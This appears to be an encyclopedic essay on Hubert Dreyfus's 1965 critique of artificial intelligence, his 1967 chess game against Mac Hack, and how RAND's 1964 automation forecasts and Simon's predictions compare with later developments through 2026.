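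Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of announcing a chess program in 1962 that made the championship seem close, while not mentioning his difficulties. Papert replied that the 1962 article described rules for people to follow to find certain winning combinations. Four months after the article, a report from the same group called its chess program "mediocre", and Dreyfus had quoted that report.

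Papert inadvertently supported another of Dreyfus's charges of exaggeration. Dreyfus had mocked the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for praising a computer's "new" proof of an elementary theorem, when the proof was some 1,600 years old. According to Papert, no program had found the proof. Marvin Minsky had worked it out in 1956 by following a proposed program's rules by hand, and people had exaggerated the story as they repeated it.

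### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A professional artificial intelligence group's newsletter reprinted the game beside his words "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

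Dreyfus was right about that sentence, and others have misquoted him much worse. *MacHack Attack* (Wall, 2008) says he claimed that no program could beat a ten-year-old. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt remembered him saying that computers would never be any good at chess. The 1965 paper contains neither statement, and it grants that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game.

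But Dreyfus had also made a claim about the future. He listed chess in Area IV and wrote that "significant developments" there would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as significant. If it did, Dreyfus's method had misled him; otherwise, the boundary he drew might lie beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers were hardly deluding themselves by aiming for that level.

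The game was a modest test of the program. Simon reportedly called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning weak players, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, judges Dreyfus a beginner. The program's tournament results are better evidence of its strength. In its first tournament it drew one game and lost four, in its second it won one and lost four, and in its third it won three and drew one. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives its rating as 1400, about the level of a good high-school player.

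### From the paper to the book

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) wrote that his criticism had embarrassed researchers into producing a competent chess program. Greenblatt remembered instead that he had seen printouts of another program's games at Stanford and thought he could do better. Dreyfus added that Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years and seemed to have reached "a point of saturation". He also repeated his charge about Simon's 1962 article almost word for word.

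The book describes a RAND meeting, the year after the paper came out, where computer scientists called the paper "sinister" and "hilariously funny". When J. C. R. Licklider of IBM defended the paper's suggestion that people and machines should cooperate, Papert objected to giving Dreyfus credit for anything.

Readers often attribute the book's best-known argument to the 1965 paper. In the book, Dreyfus divided the beliefs behind artificial intelligence into four assumptions:

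- **Biological:** the brain works with something like on-off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind processes pieces of information by formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** formal rules can capture all knowledge.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate, independent facts.

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" names only the associationist assumption, but it contains early versions of the other assumptions in Dreyfus's later book. For instance, it cites research showing that nerve cells combine signals in graded amounts, which counts against the idea that they work like on-off switches. The book's chapter on the psychological assumption keeps two of the paper's headings, with "associationist" changed to "psychological".

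Dreyfus also brought the survey up to 1967, covering newer work such as Evans's, which Papert had accused him of ignoring. He developed an idea that he had stated without defense in a 1965 footnote, that intelligence might depend on having a body. In the first edition, he thanked a group of critical readers, including Papert, for making the book harder to dismiss. The reviewer for the New York Review of Books doubted that the old chess failures were still worth retelling. Dreyfus revised the book in 1979 and again in 1992, when it became *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

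## Which predictions held up?

In RAND's own review of the 1964 forecasts, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts automatic translators and robots that eliminate jobs among the predictions that came true. Gordon, in a handbook chapter more than forty years after the study, also listed translation as "on target". Both mainly checked whether the predicted events had happened and paid much less attention to when. Gordon even counted oral contraceptives as a success, although American doctors had been prescribing them since 1960. The automation panel gave dates, and many of its forecasts look worse when judged against them.

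### The automation panel's dates

Here are ten of the panel's 25 developments. A span in the median column means that Gordon and Helmer showed the date only on a chart. Some developments have two arrival dates because their wording doesn't specify how well, or how widely, a machine has to do the job.

| Development | Median | First met | Test used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1975 | Computers track flights under radar control | About right |
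| Stores link directly to banks | 1974–1979 | 1974 | A terminal in a shop updates a bank account | Right |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | No clear date | A quarter of workers lose their jobs | Wrong |
| Automated legal look-up | 1974–1979 | 1973 | Lawyers can search the text of court decisions | Arrived slightly early |
| Translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | 1977 or 2016 | Weather bulletins, or ordinary text | Right for bulletins, about 40 years late for ordinary text |
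| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | 1972 or 2025 | One complaint, or medicine generally | Early for one complaint, decades late for medicine generally |
| Household and other service robots | 1979–1990 | 2002 or not yet | Vacuuming, or general housework | Late |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 to 2026 | Verbal questions, or picture puzzles too | At least 33 years late |
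| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 1997 or 2020 | A demonstration, or a public driverless service | Right for the demonstration, at least 10 years late for the service |
| Brain-computer links extend intelligence | 2010 | Not yet | An implant makes a healthy person more intelligent | Late |

The panel's most accurate predictions were about looking up information and passing records between computers. Lexis, a service for searching the full text of court decisions, went on sale in 1973. In 1974 a savings bank in Lincoln, Nebraska, put terminals in supermarkets that let customers deposit or withdraw money. Most shops had nothing similar until the 1980s.

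Programs that interpret medical symptoms also came early, if success with one complaint counts. In 1972 Timothy de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds reported on a program that diagnosed acute abdominal pain. It was right for about 92 percent of 304 patients, compared with 80 percent for the senior doctors. A minority of the 1964 panel had doubted that such programs would arrive within twenty years, partly because some symptoms are hard to quantify and bacteria and viruses keep adapting. Broader medical diagnosis took much longer. In June 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a system built on language models solved up to 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without reference material averaged 20 percent.

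Translation shows the same gap between a narrow task and a general one. Canada's METEO system began translating weather bulletins in 1977, but the bulletins use a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. Google Translate opened to the public in 2006, and its grammar was often poor until Google switched to neural networks in 2016.

The office forecast is hard to date because "displacement" might mean losing a job or moving to a different one. If it means losing a job, the panel was wrong. Computers took over a lot of clerical work, but the number of employed Americans rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979, when unemployment was only about 6 percent.

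Machines that had to move around mostly arrived later than the panel predicted. The panel had imagined robot "household slaves". The Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002, but few homes have a robot that can do most of the chores. Cars drove themselves along a specially prepared road near San Diego in 1997, but nobody went on to build the automated highways. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in April 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, said Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

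Brain implants already let some paralysed people control a computer, and the company Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people had its device. The panel forecast that this kind of technology would make people more intelligent, but so far the implants only restore lost abilities.

### The high-IQ machine

In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT verbal sections of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. The panel allowed questions with diagrams but didn't require them, so this arguably meets the forecast. The result came 33 years after the panel's median date and 23 years after its upper quartile.

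Machines took a little longer to solve picture puzzles. François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles similar to those in IQ tests. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted that month by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't produce an IQ score, but the jump suggests that a machine able to handle a whole IQ test arrived between 2025 and 2026.

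The delay was longer than the panel's uncertainty allowed for. The panel expected a wait of 26 years, but the actual wait, until 2023, was 59 years, about 2.3 times as long. In the study, the wait for 90 percent confidence was typically 1.8 times the expected wait, which gives a date of about 2011. A ratio of 2, the top of the study's usual range, gives 2016.

The science panel did better with the broader question that the organisers had dropped. It correctly expected that computers would not become the most significant intelligence on earth by 2013.

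### Did the ranges hold the answers?

If a panel's quartile ranges are about the right width, roughly half of the events should fall inside them. Gordon and Helmer printed ranges for only five of the automation developments, which is too few for a proper test:

- **Air traffic control (1970 to 1977): inside.** The Federal Aviation Administration finished putting computer tracking into its main US control centres in 1975. Small planes outside controlled airspace could still fly untracked, so "all aircraft" was too strong.
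- **Automatic management decisions (1977 to 1997): arguably inside.** In the 1980s American Airlines had software deciding how many cheap seats to sell on each flight. National planning did not go the same way.
- **The high-IQ machine (1984 to 2000): outside, and late.**
- **Brain-computer links (1985 to 2600): still open.** It would be hard to miss a range of 615 years.
- **International agreements guaranteeing an economic minimum (2018 to 2100): still open.** As Bauman points out, a few countries have experimented with basic incomes, but these are not international agreements.

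When the automation panel was wrong, the development usually came later than forecast. The longest delays involved language, perception and physical work in ordinary surroundings. The space forecasts were also too optimistic. The study's sketches of the future included a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

### What Dreyfus got right about the 1960s

An official report supported Dreyfus's account of translation research within a year. In November 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) told the US agencies funding the research that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and cost about twice as much. Most American funding then ended. The report wasn't entirely independent confirmation, because Dreyfus had quoted the pessimistic judgment of one committee member, Anthony Oettinger. Rough machine translation also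 proved useful sooner than the committee expected, and by 1970 the US Air Force was using a system called Systran on Russian texts.

Dreyfus was too pessimistic about machines reading print. He wrote that machines able to read books and journals seemed to be "over the horizon", with the horizon moving away ever faster. In 1976 the inventor Raymond Kurzweil unveiled a machine that read printed books aloud to blind people.

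The later history of rule-based programs supports Dreyfus more strongly. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Some were valuable, such as XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. But XCON grew to more than ten thousand rules, and people had to keep rewriting them as the products changed.

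Cyc was an even more direct test. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down the common-sense knowledge that people rely on, a task very close to the one Bar-Hillel had called hopeless. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of facts and rules. It had some practical uses, but it never came close to understanding ordinary language as well as people do.

Dreyfus's horse-racing example has a more mixed record. Gordon recalls an earlier RAND project on combining the forecasts of racing experts, which researchers could check within a day. Dreyfus granted that a machine using only the standard facts might beat an average handicapper, but said it would sometimes miss a decisive fact outside that set. From the 1980s Bill Benter made a fortune in Hong Kong with a statistical model of horse races. In a 1994 paper he explained that the model worked better when he combined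 its estimates with the public betting odds. The odds evidently contained information that his model lacked, as Dreyfus would have expected. But a program could use that information without identifying its source or listing every possible fact about a horse.

Dreyfus was also right to suggest that a person and a computer would make a strong chess team. In 2005 two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which players could use any help they liked, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything.

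### What Dreyfus got wrong about digital computers

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" also made the much larger claim that non-formal activities such as translation were "totally intractable" for digital computers. It said computers could handle complex formal activities, such as chess, only to a small extent. Dreyfus said experiments would have to show how far faster machines and better programs could go, but he thought the limit might be near. He wrote in a footnote that machines able to do the non-formal activities "could not be digital computers".

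Chess was the first clear failure of Dreyfus's claim that programs would stay weak because they played differently from people. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half points to two and a half. Dreyfus was right about the difference in play, since Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and so relied heavily on what he called counting out.

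Dreyfus also wrote that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", although for chess he called this only a practical objection. Examples have been very hard to find. The last well-known human win against a top chess program under normal tournament conditions was in 2005. Go gives his claim slightly more support. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that other researchers had found with a computer. Pelrine played without computer help, and a good human opponent would probably have noticed the trick.

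The non-formal activities took longer. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won a major photo-recognition contest with a neural network whose error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Neural translation followed in 2016. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

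Dreyfus's claim about non-formal activities was wrong by his own standard. He had asked what a digital computer could be programmed to do, and had set aside whether it would really be thinking. Passing for human in a short chat doesn't prove that a machine understands everything it writes, but his standard didn't require that.

### Do neural networks vindicate him?

A neural network contains many adjustable values. During training, a computer makes small changes to these values so that the network's outputs better match a set of examples. This means programmers don't have to write down what a cat looks like or when "pen" means a playpen.

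This is much closer to Dreyfus's picture of human skill than the programs of the 1960s were. He wrote that people usually learn the techniques for non-formal activities by example and then follow them intuitively, without appealing to rules. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wondered about a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Shannon expected that its individual parts would not have simple, easily described functions, which describes most large neural networks well.

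Language models also avoid the circle that worried Dreyfus, in which each word's meaning depends on all the others. They don't have to settle one word's meaning completely before starting on the next. A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts these lists using other words in the text. The list for "pen" can start as a mixture of the word's possible meanings and become more like "playpen" if the text mentions a toy box nearby.

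All of this runs on digital computers, which counts against Dreyfus's argument. Every adjustment is ordinary arithmetic that follows exact instructions. Running a neural network on a digital computer was also imaginable in 1965, because Frank Rosenblatt had simulated his perceptron, an early neural network, on an IBM computer in 1958.

Dreyfus's forecast fails even if neural networks count as a different kind of machine, which a digital computer only simulates. His paper gives some support for counting them that way, because he argued that a computer solving the equations for another device is not processing the same information as that device. But he used this distinction to reject a theory of how people think, and he said that simulating the brain would be impossible in practice. If neural networks are simulations of a non-digital machine, then such simulation has turned out to be practical.

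In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother warned that a neural network might generalise from its examples in ways that people would find senseless, unless it shared enough of their needs, bodies and culture. Modern networks sometimes do make such mistakes, and the go program's weakness is one example. But language models learned a great deal about human life from text alone, without human bodies or needs. Neural networks therefore support Dreyfus's claims about hand-written rules, but are strong evidence against his claims about digital computers.

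### Simon's four deadlines

Dreyfus had hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare Simon's four predictions with what had happened. None had come true by then. A computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years past the deadline.

The prediction about music is harder to judge because critics disagree. By the 1990s David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence was composing in the style of Bach well enough to fool some audiences. It worked by analysing and recombining existing pieces, and some listeners admired the results until they learned that a program had composed them. A computer arguably met the prediction in the 1990s, about three decades late.

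Simon's forecast that most psychological theories would be computer programs or statements about programs did not come true. Computer models did become important in the study of memory, language and problem solving, and psychologists now routinely talk about the mind as processing information.

Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The proof was a success, but a human had proposed the conjecture, and relatively few mathematicians depended on the answer.

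The results of 2026 are clearly important. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check. They concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their definitions look almost the same, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, while the determinant needs far fewer.

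People had already conjectured that VP and VNP were different, so AI had arguably proved that theorem without discovering it. In another result from the same month, 59 years after Simon's deadline, AI found both the answer and the proof. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables takes about n^2.25 steps, and no fewer. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.
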